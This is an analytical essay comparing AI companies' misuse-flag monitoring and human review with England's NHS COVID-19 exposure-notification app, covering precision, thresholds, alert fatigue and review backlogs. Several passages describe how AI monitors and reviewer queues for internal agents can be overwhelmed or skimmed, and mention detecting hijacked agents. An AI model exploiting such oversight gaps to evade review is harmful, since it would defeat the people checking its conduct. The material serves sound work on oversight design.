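# AI misuse flags and human review, compared with COVID-19 exposure notification

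## Flags, false alarms and the limits of review

Exposure notification and AI misuse monitoring both produce automated warnings on a large scale. Exposure notification ran on mobile phones during the COVID-19 pandemic and warned people that they might have caught the virus. AI companies use misuse monitoring to flag users who may be doing or planning something dangerous. In both cases software detects the possible problem, but a person usually has to act on the warning.

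An exposure notification is an automatic phone warning that the user was recently near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19. Apple and Google introduced a common framework in April 2020, and health authorities used it to build voluntary apps. Phones with the app exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Users who tested positive could choose to release their codes anonymously, and phones that had logged those codes at close range then displayed a warning. The recipient, an ordinary member of the public, decided alone whether to act on it.

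A misuse monitor is an automated system that scans use of an AI service for signs of prohibited or dangerous activity. A flag from the monitor marks a message, conversation or account as possibly harmful, and company staff decide what follows. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists pick out suspect conversations. Trained staff assess them in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and then dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate for closer investigation. If conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police (a referral). OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a page updated six days later, says only that staff "may review" flagged content.

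Other companies use similar systems. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of the company's Claude model. Before anyone reviews the flag, they can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or stop it altogether. Microsoft gives suspected abuse a severity score, which rises with repeated attempts to defeat the safeguards, and follows it with automated and human review. Sorting flags by urgency and likely seriousness is called triage. Each stage, or tier, dismisses some flags and passes the rest to a slower, more careful one.

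How far can AI companies use the experience with exposure notification to predict at which step misuse warnings will fail, and whether their own staff will show low response and alert fatigue? Unlike people who had the app on their phones, reviewers read warnings as part of their job. But a reviewer may see more warnings in a day than a phone user saw in the whole pandemic, and most of them may be false.

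### Why most flags can be false

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful or, for exposure notification, the share of all contacts who are infected. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Most detectors give each case a score, and the threshold is the score or standard a case must reach to trigger a warning or move up a tier.

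It is easy to mix up the false positive rate and precision. A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds as if one flag in a thousand is wrong. In fact it means that one harmless conversation in a thousand gets a flag, and if nearly all conversations are harmless, that can be an enormous number of flags. The formula makes the dependence explicit:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

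The numerator is the share of all cases that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged.

Take an invented company with round numbers. Its users hold 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are truly harmful, a base rate of one in 100,000. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. One day then looks like this:

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
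|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 90 in about 10,090, or about 0.9%. If a person spends ten minutes on every flag, the day's flags take about 1,680 hours. At six hours of review per person per day, the company needs about 280 reviewers at their desks every day, weekends included. Each of them reads 36 flags a day and meets a real case about once every three days. (A second automated tier between the monitor and the staff would shrink these numbers a great deal.)

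Better recall would hardly raise precision, because even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would have a precision of only 1%. To make half the flags true at the present recall, the company would have to cut its false positive rate about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.0009%.

Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that watches computer systems for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a million log entries a day and two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. Even a detector that caught every break-in and wrongly flagged only one harmless entry in 100,000 would have a precision of just 66%. With a hundred false alarms a day, precision drops to about 2%, and by then, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

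A company can reduce false flags by raising the threshold, but this lowers recall. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the invented company's false positive rate to 0.01% and its recall to 70%. Flags fall to about 1,070 a day, precision rises to about 6.5%, and 30 reviewers are enough. But 30 harmful conversations a day now go unflagged, up from ten. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also treat the threshold as something an operator can adjust to match how many false positives people can review. They compare monitors at false positive rates below 10%, which is reasonable in a laboratory but would allow up to a million false flags a day at the invented company.

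Published test results can hide the problem, because harmful cases are common in test sets. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied a related task, detecting when an attacker has slipped malicious instructions to an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email). In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. When they set the attack rate at 2%, one of their detectors had a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, the same detector would score about 80% on a test set that was half attacks. Precision also varied between 3.9% and 11.7% depending only on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks. A chat service popular with crime novelists and security researchers would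 presumably have many such sessions.

Courts have a similar problem with tools that mark defendants as at high risk of violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the base-rate argument to these tools and finds that the major validation studies rarely report precision at the thresholds in use.

The base rate at a real AI company is hard to estimate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure, which is a little over two referrals a day. Referrals are also a poor proxy for the base rate, because they leave out every case that the monitor missed or the staff underrated, and they may include some false alarms. Still, such a small number suggests that the gravest cases are very rare relative to the volume of ordinary use, so the invented example is probably reasonable in its general shape.

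### Four ways for a warning to fail

People often blame "alert fatigue" when a warning system disappoints, but the term covers too much. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the pop-up alerts that clinicians see in electronic health records. They called the concept poorly defined and separated two mechanisms: cognitive overload, where a clinician has too much information and too little time to tell useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitisation, where a clinician responds less to an alert as they get used to it. A 2025 scoping review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, still found mostly loose descriptions in the literature, with excessive alarms, sensory overload, desensitisation and distrust of the system grouped under one term.

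For comparing phones with AI companies, four failures need to stay apart.

An exposure warning never arrives if the infected person does not release their codes or the contact has no app. Similarly, at the invented company, ten harmful conversations a day score below the threshold and produce no flag. More diligent recipients would not catch these cases. Catching them requires wider coverage, a better detector or a lower threshold.

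Non-response means that a recipient gets a warning and does not act on it. This can happen with the first warning, before anyone has grown tired of them. Someone who would lose a week's wages by staying at home may understand the message and still go to work. Sick pay might solve that person's problem, but a more accurate app would not. Inside a company, the equivalent remedy is a rule about who must decide on an escalated case, and by when.

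Counting dismissed flags as ignored would overstate how often a company fails to respond, because a reviewer who reads a false flag and dismisses it has responded correctly. At a precision of 0.9%, more than 99 flags in 100 are false, and reviewers should dismiss them. A low rate of bans or referrals is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are neglecting their work.

Alert fatigue is a fall in attention or response caused by receiving many warnings, especially false ones. This definition covers both mechanisms that Ancker and colleagues describe. They found that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted fewer of them. Axelsson expected that if too many alarms were false, the security officer would learn to ignore them all, even where staff had time to investigate each one. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on research about operators in settings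 such as power stations and paper mills.

The remedy for fatigue depends on its cause. Ancker and colleagues reason that if clinicians cannot pick out the useful alerts, a hospital should remove the uninformative ones and reduce the workload or its complexity. If familiarity is the cause, the hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look. Hiring more reviewers would give each of them fewer misuse flags to check, but they would still see about 111 false flags for each true one.

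Overload means that flags arrive faster than the available people can review them, however attentive those people are. It is a property of the queue, unlike cognitive overload, which happens in one person's head. Exposure notification had no central queue of unread warnings, since each went straight to its recipient. It is therefore a weak comparison for AI companies on this point, and the arithmetic of queues is a better guide.

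### When the queue outgrows the staff

Suppose, in another invented case, that a review team receives 300 flags a day and clears 250. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions with limited time to review submissions, gives the rule for what happens to the pile:

tomorrow's backlog = today's backlog + arrivals − capacity (and never less than zero)

The backlog grows by 50 flags a day, reaching 1,500 after 30 days and 5,000 after 100. By Little's law, the approximate wait for a new flag is the backlog divided by the number of flags the team clears each day. If the team reviews flags in order of arrival, one that comes in after 30 days waits six days, and one that comes in after 100 days waits 20. With a 20-day wait, a user who plans an attack for next week will have carried it out before anyone opens the file, even if every reviewer is alert and conscientious.

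Hiring enough people on day 100 to clear 300 flags a day would stop the growth but leave the pile at 5,000, so a new flag would still wait about 17 days. With capacity for 350, the team would need another 100 days to work off the pile. Matching capacity to the average number of arrivals is also unsafe, because the team cannot save the idle hours of a quiet day for a busy one. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, sets the same limit, because the expected wait grows without bound once arrivals reach capacity. It adds that even a stable queue is useless if the wait is longer than the time in which someone could still prevent or undo the harm, and this stricter test seems the right one for threats of violence.

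Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. The most detailed figures on reviewers' workload come from a different kind of monitoring, of the AI agents that companies use for their own research and engineering. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of this work a week. After automated filtering and summarising, people review about 50 of them. At that pace, an incident that produced 5,000 flags for human review would take 100 weeks to clear. This is a worst case, since staff may be able to review more than they do now. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that would be enough.

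A company with too many flags can add staff, raise the threshold for flagging, or let software block the riskiest activity without waiting for a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load per reviewer and per risk tier in advance, and slowing or pausing low-priority AI agents when the load exceeds it. This works for a company's own agents, but a chat service cannot slow down members of the public as easily.

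These remedies conflict. Lowering the flagging threshold catches more harmful cases but sends more false flags to reviewers who may already be tired or behind, and raising it has the opposite effects. A manager who mistakes overload for fatigue may order training when the only problem is too few reviewers, and the training will take time away from review.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when output grows and every action gets the same human review, reviewers may begin to skim. The backlog then looks under control while reviewers miss real cases, so the age of the queue cannot by itself show that review is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes also tracking the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport screeners this way,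 by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray images. They found no public test of this kind for the people who review flags on AI companies' internal agents.

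## The NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales

The UK government launched the National Health Service (NHS) COVID-19 app in England and Wales on 24 September 2020, and the app sent about seven million exposure notifications in its first year. *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (Thompson, 2025), given to the UK's public pandemic inquiry, describes how his team built it. An earlier design had collected contact data on a central server. In June 2020 the health secretary dropped that design for the Apple and Google framework, which kept the data on users' phones. This protected privacy, but officials could not see who had received an alert or whether they then stayed at home. Researchers have had to work without that data ever since.

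### From Bluetooth signal to isolation

Each phone recorded the strength of the Bluetooth signals it picked up from other users' phones. Strength is only a rough guide to distance because surfaces reflect the signal, and Thompson points out that Bluetooth was not designed mainly to measure distance. The developers used statistical methods to smooth out the effects of these reflections. From October 2020 they also used the time gaps between successive signals, according to the UK government's *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge* (2020).

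When a user tested positive and agreed to share their codes, every other phone searched its own records for them. It looked back a fixed number of days from the start of the infected person's symptoms, or from their test if they had none, a period that *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact* calls the notification window. A phone that found a match cut the encounter into pieces of at most 30 minutes and scored each piece separately. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, give the formula:

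risk score = proximity × duration × infectiousness

Proximity had a constant value up to one metre and then fell with the square of the distance, so moving from two metres to four cut the score to a quarter. Infectiousness was zero, standard or high (2.5 times standard), depending on how near the encounter was to the day the infected person's symptoms began. Ferretti and colleagues rescale the result so that 15 minutes at two metres from someone of standard infectiousness scores 1. On that scale the threshold was 1.11 throughout the period they studied, April 2021 to February 2022. Some worked examples:

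| Distance | Time | Infectiousness | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 15 minutes | standard | 1.0 | no |
| 2 m | 20 minutes | standard | 1.33 | yes |
| 1 m | 5 minutes | standard | 1.33 | yes |
| 4 m | 30 minutes | standard | 0.5 | no |
| 4 m | 30 minutes | high | 1.25 | yes |
| 1 m | 30 minutes | high | 20 | yes |

A phone alerted its user if any single piece of the encounter scored above the threshold, and did not add the scores together. Someone who sat four metres from a colleague of standard infectiousness for an eight-hour day would have had sixteen pieces scoring 0.5 each, a total of 8, and received no alert. Five minutes at one metre would have triggered an alert.

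The alert usually arrived within four hours after the infected person shared their result, if the phone was on. The app then showed an instruction to isolate and started a countdown clock. No person looked at the case first. Dowthwaite (2021), in *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, surveyed 699 people who had the app, had deleted it or meant to install it. Only 19.5% knew that the app alone decided whom to alert, and 54% thought that people and the app decided together.

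The app could produce a warning only if both people in an encounter had it, which severely limited its reach. Thompson's team set a target of 40% of smartphone users, well above what other countries had managed, and by mid-October 2020 46% of eligible adults with smartphones had downloaded it. But downloads overstate use. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, count 13.9 million devices with contact tracing switched on at the peak in late June 2021, or 29% of people aged 16 or over. If users had mixed at random with everyone else, both people would have had a working app in only about 8% of encounters (0.29 × 0.29). Between 40% and 55% of users who recorded a positive result agreed to share it, which lowers the figure to between 3% and 5%. The real share was probably higher, since app users tended to live and work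 near each other, but most risky encounters still could not have produced a warning.

Uptake also varied by region and ethnicity. *'Use it or lose it' secret to future pandemic app success*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that 35% of surveyed smartphone users in Wales had the app by September 2021, compared with 52% in London and the south of England. Among respondents who identified as Pakistani, uptake was 33% at launch and fell to 22% in March 2021.

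### Two faults in the first five weeks

Within days of the launch, users began to see a message about a "possible Covid-19 exposure" that soon vanished. The BBC's *Disappearing Covid-19 app alerts cause alarm* reports that when one user, Lee Stanley, tapped the message, nothing opened. The app's website advised people to isolate for 14 days if the app told them they had been near a case, but people on Twitter told him it might be a false alarm.

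The message came from Apple and Google's software, which displayed it whenever the app checked an encounter with an infected person. The app then calculated a risk score, which was often too low to trigger an alert, and in those cases the user saw nothing more. In triage terms, people were seeing flags that the next tier had already dismissed. The apps in Scotland and Northern Ireland did not have this problem, apparently because they used a newer version of the software.

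As a first remedy, from 13 October the app followed each of these notices with a second one that read "we have assessed your risk and there is no need to take action" (LBC, *Covid-19 app updated after confusion around ‘phantom alert’*). An update on 29 October removed the notices altogether (UK government, *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*).

A more serious fault was invisible to users. At the national launch the developers added infectiousness to the risk score and planned to lower the threshold from 900 to 180 to compensate (on a different scale from the one in the table), but they did not lower it. The UK government disclosed this in one sentence of its 29 October post and set the threshold at 120 from that day. ITPro's *NHS COVID-19 app failed to ask users to self-isolate* quotes a government source who told the Times that the number of warnings up to then was "shockingly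 low".

Kendall and colleagues report that the new settings produced 2.9 times as many notifications per infected user. By that ratio, the app did not send about two-thirds of the warnings that the October settings would have produced in those five weeks. This overstates the effect of the mistake alone, because the update also set the threshold at 120, lower than the 180 originally planned, and improved the distance estimates.

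The two faults occurred at the same time, so some people at low risk got a frightening message while others at high risk got nothing. People could photograph the unnecessary message and complain about it, but a missing alert leaves no trace on the phone. Planted cases, like the fictitious weapons that US airport screeners see on their X-ray screens, would presumably have exposed the threshold error almost at once. Testers could have left two phones side by side for a set time, entered a positive result on one, and checked whether the other gave a warning.

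### The "pingdemic" of July 2021

By the summer of 2021 most restrictions were ending and the more infectious Delta variant was spreading. The press called an alert from the app a "ping" and the surge in alerts the "pingdemic". The Independent reported 520,194 alerts in the week to 7 July and 618,903 in the week to 14 July. The number reached a record 689,313 in the week to 21 July, according to the BBC's *NHS Covid-19 app pings rise by over 70,000 to new record*. Users entered nearly 148,000 positive tests that week, so each test led to an average of about 4.7 alerts, compared with 3.3 over the app's first year.

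An alert could keep a worker at home for ten days. Car makers asked the government for urgent exemptions, and bar staff told the BBC that they had lost a lot of money from missing shifts. Some said their manager had told them to delete the app. Supermarkets warned that the alerts threatened food supplies, as DW's *British supermarkets warn of 'pingdemic'* (2021) reported. The government let some key workers, including those in food distribution, take daily tests instead of isolating.

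Kendall and colleagues find little sign that the app was malfunctioning, although many people concluded that it was. The app did become less accurate in one sense, because an alert no longer distinguished its recipient as much from everyone else. They attribute this mostly to the number of infections in the population rather than to a change in the app's sensitivity.

Human contact tracers had more trouble with the surge. Alongside the app, NHS Test and Trace employed people to phone those who had tested positive and ask whom they had met. In the week to 21 July, they failed to reach 14% of the cases passed to them, the highest share since the previous October. Kendall and colleagues show that, over the whole year, tracers reached fewer contacts per case when cases were high, because their capacity depended on staffing, while the app could process any number of positive tests. A misuse review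 team can be overloaded in the same way.

#### Was the alert binding?

People were not legally required to isolate after an app alert, though ministers disagreed in public about how much that mattered. The BBC's *Covid-19: Crucial for pinged people to self-isolate* reported that the business minister Paul Scully said he would encourage people to isolate after an alert but that they could make an "informed decision". Another minister, Lord Grimstone, had told a large employer that the app was only an "advisory tool". Downing Street replied the same day that it was "crucial" to isolate and that businesses should help their staff to do so.

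Scully and Grimstone were right about the law. A call, text or email from Test and Trace created a duty to isolate for ten days, with fines from £1,000 for leaving early, whereas the app's alert was advice. Two people who had met the same infected person could therefore have different legal duties, depending on whether a tracer or the app had reached them first. The government could hardly have enforced isolation after an app alert, because it did not know who had received one.

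#### Did people delete the app?

YouGov found in July 2021 that 10% of online Britons had installed the app and then deleted it, and that 47% still had it. Ng's *‘What’s the point?’* gives a figure from a different poll, in which one in five people who had ever had the app had deleted it. On the same base, YouGov's figure would be about 18% (10 out of 57), so the two polls roughly agree. People could also avoid alerts without deleting the app. A fifth of YouGov's respondents with the app had contact tracing or Bluetooth switched off, and another 14% had switched it off at some time.

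Dowthwaite's survey suggests that many of the deletions came before the pingdemic. In December 2020, seven months before the record week, 81 of her respondents had deleted the app and 490 still had it, so 14% of those who had installed it had already removed it. The most common reason, given by 35% of those who deleted it, was that they did not think the app would be effective. Only nine of the 81 said that they did not want to be told to isolate. Comparing this 14% with the later 18% is rough because the samples differ, but it does not suggest that the pingdemic caused mass deletions.

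Ng's interviews, from just before restrictions ended on 19 July, include some odder reasons for giving up on the app. John Carus opened it to check in at a pub and found an isolation countdown with seven days left, although he had seen no alert. He deleted the app because he could not rely on it to warn him. Another user gave up on it after watching the crowds at the Euro 2020 football final.

Usage did decline after the peak. Kendall and colleagues count 13.9 million devices with contact tracing on in late June and 10.6 million on 24 September 2021, a fall of 24%. They think the alerts and the bad press may be to blame. But the app had also lost one of its main everyday uses. Until 19 July, pubs and restaurants in England had to display a code that customers could scan with the app to check in. Bloomberg's *Rise in Covid Tracing Alerts Reveals Scale of U.K.’s ‘Pingdemic’* reports that weekly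 check-ins fell from 10.4 million to 6.7 million as the rule ended. Some people probably deleted the app because they no longer needed it to check in.

#### The change of August 2021

On 2 August the government reduced the number of people alerted without changing the risk threshold. For infected users without symptoms, the app had checked contacts from the five days before the test, and it now checked only two. The UK government's *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate* says the dropped contacts took place when the infected person was unlikely to be at their most infectious. It also says the app would still alert "the same number of high-risk contacts", which can only be true if every contact from days three to five counts as low-risk. Some of those people must have caught the virus, so the change gave up a few true warnings to avoid a larger number of false ones,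 much as a higher threshold would have done.

Two weeks later, on 16 August, fully vaccinated contacts in England became exempt from isolation and were advised to take a PCR test (a laboratory test for the virus) instead. Around the same time, a whistleblower alleged that the app had wrongly told thousands of people to isolate. The Week's *Thousands told to self-isolate in Covid app pinging error, claims Whitehall whistleblower* reports that the health department did not challenge this account and pointed to the recent change in the app's logic.

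### How many people followed the advice?

Surveys of people who received an instruction to isolate give very different answers, from under half to nearly nine in ten:

| Survey | People asked | Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowthwaite | 66 app users who had received an alert | December 2020 | followed the advice "entirely" | 45% |
| Dowthwaite | 418 app users who had not | December 2020 | would follow it "entirely" | 71% |
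| Office for National Statistics (ONS) | contacts in England with a legal duty to isolate | 28 June to 3 July 2021 | fully adhered for the whole period | 89% |
| ONS | contacts in England with a legal duty to isolate | 9 to 16 August 2021 | fully adhered | 88% |

The 45% comes from 66 people in an online survey of 1,001 people aged 16 to 75. Dowthwaite gives a confidence interval of 42.4% to 48.6%, but that is the width expected if all 1,001 had answered. For 66 people, the usual formula gives about 33% to 57%. The 45% is also a poor measure of how many people ignored the alert. Participants chose from five answers that ran from "not at all" to "entirely", and those who had received an alert averaged 4.06, where 4 means "very much". Most of those who didn't answer "entirely" must therefore have followed a good part of the advice.

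The ONS figures come from a survey of contacts whom Test and Trace had reached and who were legally required to isolate. For late June and early July, ONS (2021) reports that 94% of those who developed symptoms fully adhered to the isolation requirements, compared with 86% of those who developed no symptoms. The August figure is from ONS's *Coronavirus and self-isolation after being in contact with a positive case* (2021).

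The gap between 45% and 89% has several possible explanations. People who risk a fine have more reason to stay at home, and to tell a government survey that they did, than people who have only received advice. People who answer a tracer's call may be unusually cooperative. The surveys also took place seven months apart, under different rules, and a single point on a five-point scale need not match the ONS definition of full adherence. Since nobody put both questions to the same people, we can't tell how much each of these contributed. Neither figure should be treated as the response rate for the app. Taking the two together, I think most people did something after an alert, and a large minority did less than they were asked to.

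Dowthwaite's comparison of intentions and behaviour is more useful, because both groups came from the same survey. Among users who had never had an alert, 71% said they would follow one entirely, far above the share of alerted users who did. Warning systems planned around how people say they would respond are therefore likely to get less compliance than expected.

Dowthwaite suggests that some recipients may have mistaken an instruction for a suggestion. When she asked people who had experienced infection or isolation how far they had followed official advice, a few who had isolated said they had never received any.

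### Repeated alerts and falling support

Users with alert fatigue would respond worse to their third alert than to their first, but none of the main studies of the app measured this. Dowthwaite questioned her participants once. Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous totals. Ferretti and colleagues had to treat each notification as if it went to a different person, because nothing in their data linked alerts on the same phone.

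The app's design also made alert fatigue unlikely. After one alert, a phone could not show another until the isolation period had ended and a further 14 days had passed. The app issued seven million alerts in a year and had 10 to 18 million active users, an average of roughly half an alert per user. A reviewer at the hypothetical AI company in the previous section, who handles 36 flags a day, would see more warnings in one shift than a phone could have shown in a year. If people stopped responding to the app, fatigue from their own alerts is unlikely to have been the main cause.

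In the ONS figures, full adherence among people with a legal duty to isolate was 89% just before the worst weeks of July and 88% in mid-August, so the surge in alerts did not visibly weaken their compliance. This is only slight, indirect evidence about people who had just an alert on their phone, because they may have behaved differently.

Support for the app, however, fell. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* (Exley, Boadu and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight survey waves between October 2020 and December 2021. The surveys began with 2,023 smartphone users and added 1,198 in July 2021. The paper sorted respondents into groups by how strongly they supported the app, and the share in supportive groups fell from 56% to 29%.

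The timing of the decline does not fit the pingdemic well. Support had already dropped to 40% by November 2020, a month after the first survey wave, which was more than half of the total decline. It recovered slightly to 44% in February 2021 and stood at 32% in the wave of 1 to 18 July, when the surge in alerts was under way. After that it fell only three more points. The early drop coincided with the vanishing notices, a second national lockdown and widespread criticism of the government. Exley and colleagues mention all of these as possible reasons, along with the pingdemic and the end of compulsory check-ins, but their data cannot separate the causes. They also found that people who distrusted the government's handling of the virus were much less likely to support the app.

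They also think the August change may have backfired by confirming the mistaken belief that the app did not work. This is plausible, though support was the same in September and December. Attitudes are also a poor guide to whether people used the app. Among the same group of smartphone users, the share with the app installed stayed at around half during the first year.

### How accurate were the alerts?

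Kendall and colleagues estimate that between October and December 2020, 5% to 7% of people who received an alert reported a positive test soon afterwards. This is a lower bound on precision because many infected people never took a test or never entered the result, and contacts without symptoms could not get a free PCR test until spring 2021. Across the whole population, there were between 1.5 and 3 infections for every reported case. If the same ratio applied to people who received alerts, precision was between about 8% and 21%.

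At the lower bound, 14 to 20 people were told to isolate for every one who later reported an infection. That is close to the 6.5% precision of the invented misuse monitor at its stricter setting. Public health officials considered this rate acceptable because a false alarm kept someone at home for up to two weeks, while a missed infection could start a chain of others. The monitor's precision would be much harder to defend if each flag led straight to a ban or a call to the police.

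Another way to judge an alert is to compare the odds of infection among users with and without one. In May 2021, when the virus was rare, the odds of a positive test were 77 times as high for users with a recent alert as for other users. At its lowest, the ratio was 2.4. The ratio would fall in this way even if the app detected close contacts equally well in both periods, because when infection is widespread, people without an alert have often caught it too.

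Thompson reports an AUC of about 0.85, which he calls "excellent", for the algorithms that estimated distance and time. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But correctly detecting a close contact doesn't show whether the virus passed between the two people. Ferretti and colleagues predicted infection with an AUC of 0.73 from the length of exposure and the local infection rate, and more elaborate machine-learning models did hardly any better. The data lacked much of what affects infection, such as ventilation and immunity.

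### How many infections did the app prevent?

Kendall and colleagues estimate that contact tracing through the app averted about one million cases in its first year, along with 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths. They multiplied five factors for each day:

cases averted = notifications × share of recipients infected × share of the infectious period affected × reduction in risky contacts × size of the onward chain

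The third factor is how much of the infectious period falls between the alert and when the person would have found out some other way, such as through symptoms. The last is the number of later infections the person would otherwise have started.

The app's data provide the first factor and a low estimate of the second, but the others rest largely on assumptions. On the crucial question of response, Kendall and colleagues assumed that an average recipient cut their risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant took over in May 2021, and by 40% afterwards. They lowered the figure to allow for changes in policy and public opinion, but nobody measured the drop. Varying the first value from 38% to 82% and the second from 20% to 60% moves the total between 450,000 and 1.4 million cases.

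A rough calculation shows that the estimate depends heavily on the size of the onward chains of infection. Seven million notifications, with 6% of recipients infected and a 60% cut in contacts, multiply to about 250,000. To reach a million, the share of the infectious period multiplied by the average number of cases per chain must equal about four. The share cannot exceed one, so each chain must contain at least four cases on average. On this account, most of the people whom the app spared from infection never received an alert.

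The estimate is cautious in using the low figure for infected recipients and in leaving out indirect benefits, such as users avoiding crowds because they did not want an alert. But it assumes that every other policy and habit would have stayed the same without the app. The study's contributors include staff of the UK Health Security Agency, which ran the app by then, and of Zühlke, the company that built it.

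The botched threshold provides better evidence because it came close to an experiment. When the October 2020 update nearly tripled the number of notifications per infected user, the estimated preventive effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, according to earlier work that Kendall and colleagues cite. If people had been ignoring the app, extra alerts would have done little. In that earlier work, the estimated reduction in cases during the first three months was 13% with a model like the one above and 24% with a statistical comparison of areas with more and fewer users. The second figure may also reflect indirect benefits or other differences between the areas.

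On 2 August 2021, at the height of the pingdemic, the government announced that the app had averted over 50,000 cases in the first three weeks of July, "assuming 60% compliance". Because this figure was based on an assumed compliance rate, it is not evidence that people were still complying.

### What the risk scores could have told users

The app calculated a score for each contact but used it only to check whether it was above 1.11. Everyone above that threshold received the same instruction, whether they had spent 20 minutes near an infected stranger or a weekend with an infected relative. Ferretti and colleagues investigated how much information this lost by comparing the scores of seven million contacts with the 240,000 positive tests that followed.

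The researchers could not follow named individuals, so they matched two sets of anonymous records. A phone sent its exposure data to the central server when it gave an alert, and sent the same data again if the user then reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure. To avoid mixing up different people, the researchers kept just the cases where only one user with a given phone model, software version and home area had received an alert that day. They then subtracted the risk each person already faced from infections in their neighbourhood.

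The score predicted reported infections, as its designers had hoped. For one part of an encounter, the probability of a reported infection rose almost linearly, by 0.3 percentage points for each unit of score. Duration mattered even more. Over the first few hours, each hour of exposure added 1.1 percentage points, so a 20-minute contact carried a risk of around 0.4% and a three-hour contact around 3.3%. Risk continued to rise over several days of exposure. The true values were higher because not every infected person reported a test.

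Most alerts came from the low end of this range. The median exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but the median for exposures that led to infection was six hours. People who had spent at least eight hours in a day with the infected person, mostly members of the same household, made up 6% of contacts but about 40% of transmissions. The app used only the riskiest half hour of each exposure, so it made poor use of duration, the best information it had.

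Ferretti and colleagues calculate that a simple cut-off of one hour would have removed over half of the alerts, which in July 2021 could have meant some 350,000 fewer a week. But the app would also have missed nearly a fifth of the transmissions it traced.

Graded warnings could soften this trade-off. Ferretti and colleagues propose an "amber" notice for people with intermediate exposure, who would take a PCR test instead of quarantining, while those with long exposure would still quarantine. In their simulations, the best version of this policy either lowered social and economic costs by 30% to 50% for a similar effect on the epidemic, or was 30% to 50% more effective at a similar cost. This works because a test is less disruptive than quarantine, so the app can ask many people who are probably not infected to take one and reserve quarantine for those most at risk.

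The study does not establish how people would react to an amber notice. Some might take it as permission to carry on as normal, while others who would have ignored ten days of quarantine might take a test. Germany's app showed warnings in two colours, so it is a closer precedent than the British one. The data exclude everyone who scored below the threshold, so they cannot be used to judge whether an even milder notice would have been worthwhile for that group. With an AUC of 0.73, many people in the amber group would have been infected and many in the red group would not.

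A graded system would also have needed enough tests that were free and quick to get, which contacts without symptoms did not have in the app's first months. England eased its instruction on 16 August 2021, when it offered vaccinated contacts a test instead of isolation. Eligibility depended on vaccination status and age, so a vaccinated person who had spent a weekend with an infected relative got the same advice as one who had stood near an infected stranger for 20 minutes.

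## Exposure notification in Finland, Switzerland and Germany

Finland, Switzerland and Germany also built apps on the Apple and Google framework, and Finnish and Swiss researchers followed users through more of the notification process than researchers did in England and Wales. In most countries, infected users had to enter a one-time code confirming their positive test before the app could warn their contacts. At first, health staff often issued these codes by hand, so users often had to wait for one, although nobody had to review the warnings themselves.

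### Six points of failure

Masel, Petrie and colleagues (2023), in *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*, list six things that must all go right before a warning can stop an infection from spreading:

1. The infected person has the app when they meet the contact.
2. The contact has it too.
3. The app detects the encounter and rates it as high risk.
4. The infected person gets a positive test result in good time.
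5. The result quickly triggers a warning.
6. The contact changes their behaviour enough to avoid infecting someone else.

If the six steps are independent, their success rates multiply. With 80% success at each step, the app reduces transmission by 0.8⁶, or 26%. With 40% at each, the reduction is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. Halving every success rate cuts the effect by a factor of 64.

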